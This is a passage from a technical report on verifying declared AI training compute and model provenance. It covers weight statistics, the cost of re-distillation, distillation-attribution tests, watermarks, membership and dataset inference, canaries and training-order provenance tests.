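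A language model can recognize light training from a network's weights. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers as plain text, without tools. The model correctly inferred from running variances near 0.729 that one network had trained for about three steps. It also noticed that networks trained on 2,400 photos of fast food looked lightly trained. In one, 95.8% of the first-layer weights were still within the range PyTorch uses for initialization. The networks had only about 125,000 weights, and Ahmed tested most of the networks once.

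This way of estimating the number of training steps also stops working early in training. After 73 steps, the starting value contributes less than 0.0005 to the running variance, which rounds to zero at the three decimal places Ahmed supplied. Llama-style language models don't use batch normalization, so they don't have these running averages.

PyTorch's batch normalization counts the batches it has processed, and a full training checkpoint usually includes the optimizer's step counter. But releases of finished weights normally omit the optimizer's data, and a developer can edit or delete a counter without affecting the model's output. Even a genuine count covers only the steps since the last reset. To convert it into an amount of computation, the examiner also needs to know how many tokens each step used.

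### Predictions learned from many small networks

Researchers can also train a predictor on many networks with known histories instead of looking for a particular sign. *Classifying the classifier* (Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues, 2020) did this with 16,000 small image classifiers. From the weights, its predictors could identify the dataset, optimizer, activation function and type of initialization fairly accurately, but not the batch size, which an examiner needs to convert steps into tokens. Much of the evidence about the optimizer was in the bias weights, which many language models lack.

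*Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues, 2020) shows that simple statistics of each layer's weights can predict the accuracy of networks with 4,970 weights almost perfectly. Every network in the study was trained for 86 epochs (passes through the data), so the result doesn't show whether weights also reveal how long a network was trained.

Schürholt, Kostadinov and Borth (2021), in *Hyper-Representations*, predicted a network's training epoch from its weights. They measured success by R², which is 100% for perfect predictions and 0% for always guessing the average. When the networks differed only in their random seed, R² was about 97%. It was 50% to 53% in four collections with varied settings and a fixed seed, and 17% in a collection where both varied. The predictor therefore worked well only when the settings were already known.

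Applying this approach to frontier models would require a large collection of them with known histories, which would be far too expensive to train. General-purpose language models can judge weights without such a collection, but the recent experiments with them use small networks and mostly test something other than the amount of training. In *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), for example, Claude had to work out what kind of text a small transformer had learned from. Nikolić (2026) estimates a minimum number of weights from how well a model continues famous texts, in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, but an examiner who has the file can count the weights directly.

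### Which signs survive a disguise

The table assumes that the short fine-tune moves the weights only slightly, as most of the fine-tuning runs described earlier did.

| Sign | Reordering units | Rescaling | Rotating the residual stream | Short fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall size of a matrix | No change | Changes | No change | Little change |
| Tail of its singular values | No change | Can change | No change | Little change |
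| Weibull shape k | No change | Can change | Can change | Little change |
| Mean, variance and percentiles of a layer | No change | Changes | Can change | Little change |
| Running averages | Move with their units | Change | Not applicable | Early trace soon disappears |
| Step counter | No change | No change | No change | Continues or restarts |

Rescaling a matrix's units by different amounts can change its k and α. This includes folding in the normalization gains before a rotation. Multiplying the whole matrix by one number changes the size of its entries but not its k or α.

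Rotation can make a model look less trained. Each rotated weight is a sum of many products, and such sums tend to follow a bell curve, so k can move back towards 1.20. Inside an attention head, a suitable invertible map can give the value matrix any set of nonzero singular values. This doesn't change the product of the value and output matrices, but the studies by Fan and Ding give reference values only for separate matrices.

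### Settings that imitate longer or shorter training

Developers can produce misleading signs without trying to. If the change in k depends on the product of steps, learning rate and weight decay, a run with half the steps and twice the learning rate of another could look the same.

Some newer training methods directly control these signs of training. Wen and colleagues' *Hyperball* method keeps each attention and MLP matrix at its initial size throughout training, so an examiner can't use the size to estimate the length of the run. *AdamC*, a variant of AdamW, adjusts weight decay along with the learning rate to keep the settled size constant. *AlphaDecay* (2025) uses the tails of the singular values to set a different weight decay for each part of the model, and *One LR Doesn't Fit All* (2026) uses them to set a learning rate for each layer. These methods are all meant to improve training,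 but an examiner who didn't know about them could badly misjudge a run.

### Hiding computation and exaggerating it

A developer subject to a cap has a reason to make a long run look short, so the examiner needs a lower limit on the computation used. Settled weights and heavy tails can at best show that a model is past the early part of training, a point it reaches with far less computation than the caps under discussion allow. The developer could also use computation that leaves almost no trace in the weights, since a step with a learning rate near zero takes as much computation as any other.

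A model's quality gives a rough lower limit on the computation used to train it. If no known method could reach the model's loss with the declared computation, the declaration is doubtful. This limit falls as training methods improve. In Wen and colleagues' tests, AdamW needed 1.2 to 1.3 times as many tokens as a Hyperball method to reach the same loss. An examiner who assumed AdamW could therefore estimate 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a run that used a Hyperball method and stayed within a cap of 10²⁴.

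A model's ancestry can give a firmer lower limit on its training. If a supposedly new model descends from gpt-oss-120B, its history includes that model's training, which by Scher and colleagues' estimate was already far above the cap, so the examiner doesn't need to estimate the amount of training from the weights.

A developer who falsely claims to have done a large amount of original training has the opposite motive, and the examiner needs an upper limit on the amount of training. If the developer copied another company's model, the weights really did go through long training, so signs of training length won't expose the false claim, but tests of ancestry might.

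The early signs are useful if the developer trained a new model only briefly. Random-looking singular values throughout the attention products would be hard to reconcile with a claim of trillions of training tokens, and function-preserving changes inside the heads couldn't produce such values. A k of 1.20 in the MLP matrices wouldn't prove that training was brief, because Ding found almost the same value in a model trained on 36 trillion tokens.

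## Re-distillation into a freshly initialized model

A developer who expects the examiner to compare weights can discard the old weights by re-distilling the model into a freshly initialized student. Because the student starts from its own random weights, an ancestry test that finds it unrelated to its teacher is correct, and a more sensitive test would give the same result.

Many models described as distilled didn't start from fresh weights. *KDFP* (2026) notes that much earlier work built the student from the teacher with some layers removed. Such a student inherits weights, so an ancestry test should link it to its teacher. Other students start from a third model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B began as Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B and then trained on answers written by DeepSeek-R1, so its weights should match Qwen's and not DeepSeek-R1's. Only a student with fresh weights has no parent for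 the test to find, and its developer has to train it from scratch.

### What it costs

Suppose the original model has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer now trains a student of the same size on 1 trillion tokens. The teacher must also process those tokens, but only to make predictions, which takes two operations per weight per token.

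| Step | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × 70 billion × 1 trillion | 4.2 × 10²³ |
| Running the teacher | 2 × 70 billion × 1 trillion | 1.4 × 10²³ |
| Total | | 5.6 × 10²³ |

The total compute is about 9% of the original run's. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a realistic rate for a recent AI chip, 1,000 chips would finish in about 16 days. That is well below the thousands of chips running for months that Baker and colleagues had in mind for their monitoring scheme.

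A smaller student takes less computation to train, but the saving is limited because the teacher still has to run. If the student has 8 billion weights, the total falls to 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, three quarters of which goes to running the teacher. Running the teacher takes more computation than training the student once the student has less than a third of the teacher's weights.

### How much capability the student keeps

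A teacher's predictions contain more information than plain text. After "She poured the milk into the", a training document supplies one next word, while the teacher might give 60% to "glass", 30% to "bowl" and 10% to "jug". Distillation usually minimizes the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is the sum, over all possible tokens, of the teacher's probability times the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. The divergence is zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. If the student gives the three words 40%, 40% and 20%, it is 0.088 nats.

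Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured how far this helps, using models with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights and up to 512 billion training tokens. Their formula for the student's loss has the form

L_S = L_T + g × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

Here L_T is the teacher's loss, N is the number of weights in the student, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The function g depends on the teacher's loss and on the loss the student would have reached without a teacher, and the other letters are fitted constants. As N and D grow, the second term shrinks and the student's loss approaches the teacher's. A better teacher lowers the first term but is harder to imitate, so beyond some point improving the teacher makes the student worse.

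Busbridge and colleagues conclude that distillation beats ordinary training only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, and only up to an amount of compute that grows with the student's size. A developer disguising a finished model already has the teacher. But given enough tokens, ordinary training does at least as well, so distillation helps early in training but doesn't remove the need for a long run.

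A smaller experiment shows how big that head start can be. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) trained a student with 1.7 billion weights on 50 billion tokens, using a teacher of the same size that had trained on 300 billion. The figures in the distillation column below are approximate because they were calculated by applying the paper's average percentage gains to the ordinary model's scores.

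| | Ordinary training, 50 billion tokens | Distillation, 50 billion tokens | Ordinary training, 80 billion tokens | Teacher, 300 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on text like the training data | 12.2 | 11.8 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| Perplexity on other text | 15.7 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 12.8 |
| Accuracy on 15 benchmarks | 40.1% | 41.8% | 41.9% | 43.2% |

On the last two measures, using the teacher helped as much as about 30 billion extra tokens of ordinary training, while running it took as much computation as training on 17 billion extra tokens. On text like the training data, the gain was barely enough to make up for that computation. The student was much closer in perplexity to an ordinary model with the same budget than to its teacher, and about halfway between them in accuracy. These figures are also favourable, because Lu and Liu chose the best mixture of teacher predictions and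 real text separately for each measure.

The 70-billion-weight student would probably fall short by at least as much. It would be trained on only 14 tokens per weight, compared with 29 for the student in this experiment, while its teacher was trained on 214 per weight, compared with 176. Better methods could narrow the gap, but the known improvements are small. *Perturbing Inputs Improves Pretraining Distillation* (2026), which also starts from random weights, lowered the loss by 0.013 nats by altering the student's input while giving the teacher clean text. In Lu and Liu's experiment, the distilled student was still about 0.15 nats behind its teacher.

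The developer can also train the copy on more tokens. Each additional trillion takes another 5.6 × 10²³ FLOP, so at about 11 trillion tokens the re-distillation uses as much computation as the original run. The 9% figure therefore applies to a weaker copy, and a developer who insists on the full capability may need close to the computation of training a new model.

A compromise that takes less compute is to pretrain the fresh student on ordinary text, then fine-tune it on the teacher's answers. This can pass on skills such as step-by-step reasoning without the teacher having to process a trillion tokens. Most research on detection examines this kind of distillation, but nearly always with students that somebody else had already pretrained.

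### Whose computation counts

The total training compute for a re-distilled model depends on whether it includes the teacher's own training. With the figures above, including it takes the total from within the draft agreement's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP to almost seven times the cap.

| Computation included | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training the student | 4.2 × 10²³ |
| Training the student and running the teacher | 5.6 × 10²³ |
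| Both of these and the teacher's own training | 6.9 × 10²⁴ |

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose that regulators count everything a developer spends on a project, including the training of a teacher model. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of under $6 million. They say the model owed much to distillation from DeepSeek-R1, and that the figure left out the cost of training R1. They argue that guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would let developers omit large parts of the work by counting only end-to-end training and leaving out discarded branches of development.

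Casper, Bailey and Schreier would exempt free resources that someone else has released openly, because an open model's history is often impossible to reconstruct and anyone can use the model anyway. But a developer could then publish a half-finished model, download it again and leave its cost out of the count. To close this loophole, they suggest still counting anything the same developer released recently, for example within six months before the new project began.

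Under these principles, a developer who re-distilled someone else's open 70-billion-weight model would report 5.6 × 10²³ FLOP, while one who had secretly trained the teacher would have to report the full 6.9 × 10²⁴. An examiner couldn't tell the two students apart by their ancestry. The draft agreement offers a better chance of catching the second developer because it requires developers to submit their training code and data before a run of this size. Inspectors would see from the code that training depends on a second model, and could ask where that model came from.

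### Measuring the change since an earlier checkpoint

Without such records, the examiner has to look for signs of the teacher in the student's behaviour. The probability the suspect assigns to each candidate teacher's answers is a poor guide, because some teachers write text that any model can predict easily. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, correct for this by measuring how much more predictable each teacher's answers are to the suspect than to an earlier checkpoint of it, called the reference. In the made-up example below, losses are in nats per token.

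| | Suspect's loss | Reference's loss | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from teacher A | 0.90 | 1.30 | 0.40 |
| Answers from teacher B | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The suspect looks closer to B by raw loss, but training moved it mostly towards A. The method needs token probabilities from the suspect and the reference, and text from each candidate teacher, but not the questions the developer used for distillation.

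Rawat and colleagues fine-tuned four small pretrained models on answers from three teachers and kept the 19 students that improved. They scored the three teachers and one uninvolved model on 200 questions from a different source. The method ranked the true teacher first for all 19 students, while ranking by raw loss did so for only 2. The smallest reported p-value, 4 × 10⁻¹²¹, is the chance of picking the right one of four candidates 200 times in a row by random guessing. That calculation assumes an unrelated model would match a candidate at random on each question, but it could resemble one candidate more than the others on every question.

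Their detection test deals with it more directly by flagging a teacher only if its lead over the runner-up is significantly above a threshold and two sets of questions point to the same teacher. These requirements lowered the number of students caught to 13 of 19. The test caught all 12 students of the two reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps, but only one of the seven students of Llama-3.3-70B.

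To check for false accusations, Rawat and colleagues removed the true teacher from the candidates and ran the test again. They found none when they set the threshold using other students of the same teachers, but 5 in 19 cases when they used students of other teachers. An examiner facing an unknown teacher would have to set the threshold the second way.

The method also worked on seven public models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. It ranked DeepSeek-R1 first of ten candidates for all seven, and the stricter test flagged it as the teacher for six. When DeepSeek-R1 was not among the candidates, the test flagged none of them. But when the researchers scored only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, without the reasoning, the method never picked the right teacher. Several companies hide their models' reasoning or show only summaries, so an examiner would have much weaker evidence about those teachers.

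None of these experiments covers a freshly initialized student. If the developer used the teacher from the first step, the only checkpoint from before the distillation is the random initialization, which gives every token roughly the same probability. Subtracting its loss lowers every teacher's score by about the same amount, so the teachers are ranked almost as they would be by raw loss, which found 2 teachers out of 19. The method can help if the developer first pretrained the student on ordinary text and kept a checkpoint from that stage, but the examiner would have to get that checkpoint from the developer, who has a reason not to keep it.

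### Attribution from sentence patterns

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, need only text. Their method, SCOUT, ignores what the models say and compares how they build sentences:

1. Replace every word in the answers with its part of speech, and count all sequences of three to five such tags. "The answer is correct", for instance, becomes determiner, noun, verb, adjective.
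2. Average the counts over each candidate teacher's answers to get its profile, and drop the 15% of sequences that vary least between candidates.
3. Measure the distance between the suspect's answers and each profile.
4. Adjust each distance by how far the other candidates' answers typically are from the same profile, so that a candidate with an average style doesn't seem close to everyone.
5. Name the closest candidate if its lead over the next one exceeds a threshold, and otherwise name nobody.

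Jang and colleagues tested this on 12 public models that others had developed from students of DeepSeek-R1, mostly by reinforcement learning. SCOUT picked DeepSeek-R1 for all 12, whether the questions were about mathematics or everyday conversation, and rejected it for the two base models from before the distillation. With only five mathematics questions, it got an average of 10.7 out of 12 right. The reference-based method also found all 12 with mathematics questions, but with the two sets of conversational questions it found none and 4. When the reference was a checkpoint that had already been through the distillation, it found 3.

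The researchers also repeated the controlled test with their own groups of 19 students, one group trained on mathematics and the other on conversation. In the table, a false accusation means that a test identified a teacher after the researchers had removed the true one.

| Test | Students caught | False accusations, teacher used in setting the threshold | False accusations, new teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
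| Reference-based, as first published | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 5 of 19 |
| Reference-based, repeated on mathematics | 11 of 19 | 3 of 19 | 10 of 19 |
| Reference-based, repeated on conversation | 13 of 19 | 5 of 19 | 12 of 19 |
| SCOUT, mathematics | 18 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| SCOUT, conversation | 15 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 |

SCOUT's zero false-accusation rates are encouraging, particularly compared with the reference-based method's poor results in the repetition, but they come from small samples. Even if the 19 cases were independent, seeing no false accusations would be compatible with a true rate of up to 15%, and they are not fully independent because the students share four base models and three teachers.

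SCOUT needs no earlier checkpoint, so it looks better suited to a freshly initialized student, though all the students in these tests had pretrained weights. Its accuracy drops sharply when the candidates include close relatives of the teacher, and enough later fine-tuning can hide the original teacher. Jang and colleagues therefore warn that a developer may have used a teacher even if SCOUT doesn't detect one.

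### Two methods that don't carry over easily

An examiner usually has the student's weights but may be able to query the teacher only through a company's API. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this situation. The method uses the student's weights to generate inputs on which the student is confident, sends them to each candidate teacher, and picks the teacher whose outputs best match the student's. It improved accuracy over the strongest alternative by 59.6% on CIFAR-10 and 71.2% on ImageNet, two standard image datasets.

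The CIFAR-10 experiment comes closer to re-distillation than the language-model studies. Each teacher taught students of four different designs, and a student of a different design can't copy its teacher's weights. But Shi and colleagues tested only image classifiers and image generators. For classifiers, the method makes its inputs realistic by matching the running averages stored in batch normalization layers, which Llama-style models don't have. In its main form, the method also always selects one of the candidates as the teacher, even for a student that had none, so it doesn't control for false positives. A threshold could turn it into a yes-or-no test, but an examiner would first have to calibrate the threshold on independently trained models.

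In *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) trace the origin of individual sentences in a distilled model's reasoning. They calculate each sentence's probability under the teacher, the distilled model and the student before distillation. If the probability is much higher under the teacher than under the original student, they attribute the sentence to the teacher. If the teacher and original student roughly agree but the probability under the distilled model is different, usually higher, they class the sentence as a habit that distillation strengthened. In the public models they examined, these two classes made up more than 70% of sentences on average.

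The method was intended for studying how distillation works, and its main analysis has no unrelated teacher as a control. It would mislead if the student were freshly initialized, because the student before distillation would be a random network that gives every sentence a probability near zero. Almost any sentence that is likely under a competent model would then count as coming from the teacher, and an independently trained model would produce the same result.

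### Watermarks that pass to the student

The owner of a teacher model can prepare for later disputes by watermarking the model's outputs. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), te Lintelo, Wu and Picek do this for mixture-of-experts models. They choose a secret quarter of the vocabulary, called the green list, and train three of the model's experts to favour it slightly. To check a text, the owner runs it through the watermarked model to find the positions where those experts are active, and counts how many of the next tokens are green. The owner then compares this count with the number expected from a copy of the model without the watermark. If the owner expects 25 green tokens at 100 such positions and finds 40, the excess is about 3.5 standard deviations.

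To test whether the watermark survives distillation, te Lintelo and colleagues had two watermarked models write about 20 million tokens each, and fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on that text. This student has no experts, so it could learn the preference for green tokens only from the text. The detector flagged 79.2% of the student's texts with one teacher and 81.1% with the other.

The controls are better than in most of this research. The threshold must keep false alarms near 1% on four kinds of innocent text: text by people, by the teacher without its watermark, by another model family, and by a harmless fine-tune of the same base model. Students trained on the same prompts by unwatermarked teachers triggered the detector on 1.4% and 1.3% of texts. An examiner can combine many texts from one suspect, but these error rates are per text, not per model. If an innocent model uses green-list words unusually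 often, testing more of its text will repeat the error, so the examiner should also check how often the detector wrongly flags whole control models.

The examiner needs only text from the suspect model, which is easy to arrange. The teacher's owner must have planted the watermark before the distillation and must supply both versions of the teacher and the secret list. The method therefore suits a company whose rival has copied its model, but it doesn't work against a developer who re-distils its own undeclared model, because that developer would have to provide the evidence against itself.

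In a wider comparison, *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) got less encouraging results. Three other kinds of planted signal didn't consistently survive in students, and a lineage check that compared answers to diagnostic questions didn't reliably rank students above unrelated models. Most of these students trained on only 1,000 answers, compared with 40,000 in the watermark experiment, so the results don't directly conflict. But they do mean that we can't infer much about other watermarks or training methods from success with one of each.

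### When a match has an innocent explanation

A correct detection shows that the suspect learned from a teacher's text, but not that the developer re-distilled the teacher or even ran it. Companies and researchers publish large collections of model answers, and people post many more online. s1.1-32B, one of the seven public students of DeepSeek-R1 in the reference-based study, learned from such published collections. A developer who pretrains on recent web pages will include some model-written text without trying to.

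Very little training on a teacher's outputs may be enough to identify the teacher. Rawat and colleagues checked one student repeatedly during fine-tuning and could already identify the right teacher after 32 examples. This sensitivity helps with finding a teacher but not with judging how much the developer relied on it, since the method would identify the same teacher whether the student had imitated a few dozen answers or a trillion tokens.

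Teacher models also learn from one another. The reference-based method ranked DeepSeek-R1 first among possible teachers of Alibaba's QwQ-32B, released in March 2025, and ranked QwQ's November 2024 preview version near the top for DeepSeek-R1. The release dates mean both could be true. But if a model passes on habits it learned from its teacher, a student of either will resemble both. For this reason, Rawat and colleagues treat these findings as preliminary. Their method also assumes at most one teacher, but a developer may use several.

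A trait that seems specific to one company's models sometimes appears in other models too. OpenAI's o1 and o3 use unusual characters more often than most models, and Rawat and colleagues found that four student models trained on o1's answers had acquired this trait. Three of the nine control models also showed a statistically significant effect, and all three were versions of Google's Gemma 3. The effect was smaller in these controls than in the students, so its size still separated the two groups in this sample, but a test based on significance alone would have wrongly identified all three as trained on o1's answers.

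An examiner would ideally compare the suspect with several models trained from scratch on the same public text, including its model-written answers, but never distilled from the alleged teacher. If the suspect matches that teacher much more closely than any of them does, across many kinds of text, ordinary exposure to public text becomes a poor explanation. This comparison requires pretraining several models. Until someone does that, a match can contradict a declaration that the training data contained no other model's outputs, but it can't show that the suspect is a re-distilled copy.

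## Evidence about training data that survives changes to the weights

Function-preserving transformations don't change a model's outputs, so a test that uses only outputs gives the same result before and after the disguise. For example, if a developer declares that the training text contained no virology papers, an examiner can measure how well the model predicts virology papers without first aligning any weights.

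Rounding errors from transforming the weights change a model's loss much less than training on a document can. For a model with a perplexity of 10, the drift that Long and colleagues measured after 10,000 transformations in 32-bit arithmetic would be at most about 0.001 nats per token. Training on a document once can change the loss on that document by about 0.02 nats per token.

Changes to a model's weights can weaken tests that use its internal values. Cretu, de Montjoye and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Effect of Misalignment on Membership Privacy in the White-box Setting*, trained comparison classifiers on known data to learn how internal values differ between training examples and new ones. Separately initialized models learn similar features in different hidden units, which badly weakened tests based on activations and sometimes weakened tests based on gradients. Aligning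 the models first helped. A developer who shuffled a model's hidden units would cause the same misalignment.

### Testing a single document

*Membership inference* tests whether a particular example was in a model's training data. The simplest version flags a text if the model's loss on it is low. Like ranking candidate teachers by raw loss, this has the weakness that some texts are easy for any model to predict.

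The remedy is again to compare the suspect's loss with that of a *reference model* that didn't train on the document. In the likelihood-ratio test, LiRA, the examiner trains many reference models, some with the document and some without. Suppose the loss averages 2.45 with the document and 2.50 without it, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both cases. If the suspect was equally likely beforehand to have trained on the document or not, a loss of 2.44 makes it about twice as likely that it did.

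It is hard to tell whether a large language model was trained on a particular document, because training usually uses each document about once among trillions of tokens. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites Duan and colleagues, whose tests on Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights did barely better than chance. They also attribute the poor results to near-duplicates, which make texts inside and outside the training data harder to tell apart.

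Better tests help only somewhat. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 reference models to run LiRA on models with up to 1 billion weights. With 128 reference models per test and one pass through the data, the AUROC was between 0.55 and 0.70. Training a small model for two passes over half the data, instead of one pass over all of it, raised the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.74.

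Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues ran the most controlled experiment, published in October 2026 as *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They used OLMo 2 1B, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, released the order of its training data, and repeated the model's last 50 billion tokens of pretraining with some documents swapped in. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one from each pair to insert. The institute's own run used the same data apart from the insertions, so it shows how the model would have behaved without them.

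The main results cover 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model. Inserting one document of a pair into the training data once lowered its loss by 0.022 nats per token more than its partner's, and the inserted document improved more in 85% of pairs. But at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the other documents, the test detected only 3.8% of the inserted ones. If 1 in 500 candidate documents had been in the training data, fewer than 1 in 100 flags would be correct.

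Some documents are easier to identify than others. With a separate threshold for each source, the test found 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange but only 5.5% of full arXiv papers. It found 79% of arXiv papers inserted eight times, although that threshold was based on only about 100 comparison papers.

### Pooling weak evidence

*Dataset inference* tests whether a developer used a whole collection, which is often closer to what a declaration covers. It combines many scores that are each almost useless alone.

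If a test has an AUROC of 0.52 per document and its scores follow a bell curve, training documents score on average 0.071 standard deviations higher than other documents. With 10,000 suspect and 10,000 comparison documents, each average has a standard error of 0.01 standard deviations, and the difference between the averages has a standard error of 0.014. The expected difference is about five standard errors, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 3 times in 10 million.

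| AUROC per document | Documents needed in each set for five standard errors |
|---|---|
| 0.52 | 10,000 |
| 0.55 | 1,600 |
| 0.60 | 390 |
| 0.70 | 90 |

These numbers assume that the documents are independent. Ten thousand pages that largely copy one another would count for far fewer.

Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, turned this idea into a procedure:

1. Collect a suspect set and a comparison set of the same kind of text. The developer must never have had access to the comparison set.
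2. Split each set into halves A and B.
3. Calculate 52 membership scores for every text in the A halves, and fit a linear model that weights the scores to separate suspect from comparison texts.
4. Apply those weights to the B halves, and use a t-test to check whether the suspect texts look more like training data.

The split matters because weights fitted to one group of texts will separate that group partly by chance. Maini and colleagues tested Pythia models on 20 parts of their training corpus, the Pile, and 1,000 texts were enough to get a p-value below 0.1 for each part. Comparing two sets of unseen texts never produced a p-value that low. A threshold of 0.1 would be too lenient for an accusation, though many of the p-values were far lower.

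Matching documents in pairs reduces the number needed to detect training on a collection. The table shows how many pairs Banaei and colleagues needed for an 80% chance of detection at a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Reference model | AUROC for one document | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| None (loss alone) | 0.519 | Not reported |
| Published checkpoint from before the last stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| Official run with the same data in another order | 0.745 | 14 |
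| Official run with the same data in the same order | 0.767 | 13 |

The published checkpoint is the most realistic reference for an examiner to use. If an ancestry test has identified a suspect model's public parent, the parent can serve as the reference, and its weights don't need aligning because the comparison uses only its outputs. A result of five standard errors would take about 340 pairs with the published checkpoint and 50 with the best reference.

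### When the two sets differ for another reason

Pooling papers makes every difference between the sets easier to detect, including differences that training didn't cause. Suppose the suspect papers are slightly easier to predict than the comparison papers, enough to give an AUROC of 0.52 on a model that trained on neither. With 10,000 papers in each set, that result is about five standard errors above the 0.5 expected by chance.

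The date of a text is a common source of such differences. Many studies of membership inference compared articles from before a model's training cutoff with later ones. Maini and colleagues replaced the older Wikipedia articles in one such benchmark with articles they knew were not in Pythia's training data. The test still reached an AUROC of about 0.7, so it was detecting the difference in date.

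Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that choosing comparison text more carefully isn't enough to establish a test's false-positive rate. An examiner needs to know how the model would have behaved without the disputed text, and outsiders can't retrain a commercial model to find out.

Unpublished drafts don't solve this, because publishing a text changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter". A model that trained on none of the books would still assign a higher probability to the published version, because it would have trained on reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles about Harry Potter. Similarly, training on textbooks and news reports could raise the probability a model assigns to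 virology papers it never trained on.

Banaei and colleagues found that inserting arXiv papers into the training data also lowered the loss on arXiv papers that neither model had trained on, by 0.042 nats per token. That is nearly twice the further drop of 0.023 nats per token on a paper that was itself inserted. When they compared 13 of the uninserted papers with StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials.

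Even the training and test questions of one benchmark can differ too much for dataset inference to work reliably. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) applied the method to three sizes of OLMo 2, using test questions as the comparison set. It correctly detected training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But it also flagged the training questions of MMLU and DROP for all three models, although the developer had used neither. Across three methods, only 201 of 335 checks gave the correct verdict.

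In one of those methods, from *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025), a language model writes the comparison texts. With 2,000 texts per set, the imitations were poor. A classifier could tell them from real text without using the suspect model, with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90, and only 12 of 32 verdicts were correct. With a generator trained on far more text, 23 of 32 were correct. According to the paper, a test that finds nothing is inconclusive, so it can't confirm a declaration that a dataset was absent.

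### Canaries and private rephrasings

Randomness introduced before training can give the examiner a valid comparison. A *canary* is a random string that someone adds to a text before publishing it, such as a nine-digit number hidden in a web page's code. The examiner later ranks the real canary against alternatives that were equally likely to be drawn. If the model's training didn't depend on which string was drawn, the chance that the real canary ranks among the top k of N candidates is at most k/N. Ranking in the top 10 of 10,000 therefore gives a p-value of 0.001, whatever else the model trained on.

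A canary string has to be meaningless so that nobody quotes it or writes about it. Under an international agreement, inspectors could ask repositories of restricted papers to put a different canary in each file. The inspectors could then use Fisher's method to combine the results for the different canaries.

A single canary may leave little trace. Banaei and colleagues also inserted synthetic texts, including random tokens. These showed a larger average effect than ordinary documents, but their scores varied so much that the AUROC was only 0.645. Repeating a canary should make it easier to detect, since the effect for ordinary papers grew almost in proportion to the number of copies.

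In *STAMP Your Content*, Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025) use rephrasings instead of meaningless strings. A language model rewrites each document several times, with a different random watermark key each time. The owner publishes one version and keeps the others private. Later, the owner uses a paired t-test to check whether the published versions are more predictable to a suspect model than the private ones.

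Having the same model write every version avoids a serious bias. A simple word-count classifier distinguished human originals from machine rephrasings with an AUROC above 0.8 on four of five benchmarks, but it did no better than chance at telling apart rephrasings made with different keys.

Rastogi and colleagues added published rephrasings of four benchmarks to 6.7 billion tokens of further training for a Pythia model. Each question appeared once, and each benchmark made up less than 0.001% of the text. Tests for whether the model had trained on the benchmarks gave p-values between 7 × 10⁻⁶ and 7 × 10⁻⁴. In 12 checks on texts that the model hadn't trained on, the lowest p-value was 0.07. However, the rephrasings are meant to be read, so other pages may quote them, and a significant result could come from those quotations.

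Both methods require action before training starts, so they can't help with text that is already public in only one version.

### The order of the training data

A developer's random shuffle of the training data can serve the same purpose without any planted data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* relies on later training partly overwriting earlier training, so that models tend to predict recent examples slightly better. Its simplest test calculates the rank correlation between the probabilities a suspect model assigns to a reference model's training examples and the order in which the reference model saw them. If the suspect has no connection with that training run, any correlation is due to chance, because the order was random.

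The correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but the examiner can use many examples. With a million examples, chance correlations are about 0.001 in size, so a correlation of 0.01 is ten standard deviations from zero. Subtracting an independent reference model's log-probabilities cuts the number of examples needed by about a factor of ten.

In tests of more than 40 fine-tuned descendants of Pythia and OLMo models, all but six had p-values of 10⁻⁸ or lower. Fine-tuning hid the evidence in three small models, whose p-values were above 10⁻⁵, but it also made them much worse, raising their loss on pretraining data from about 3 to between 4.5 and 5.6.

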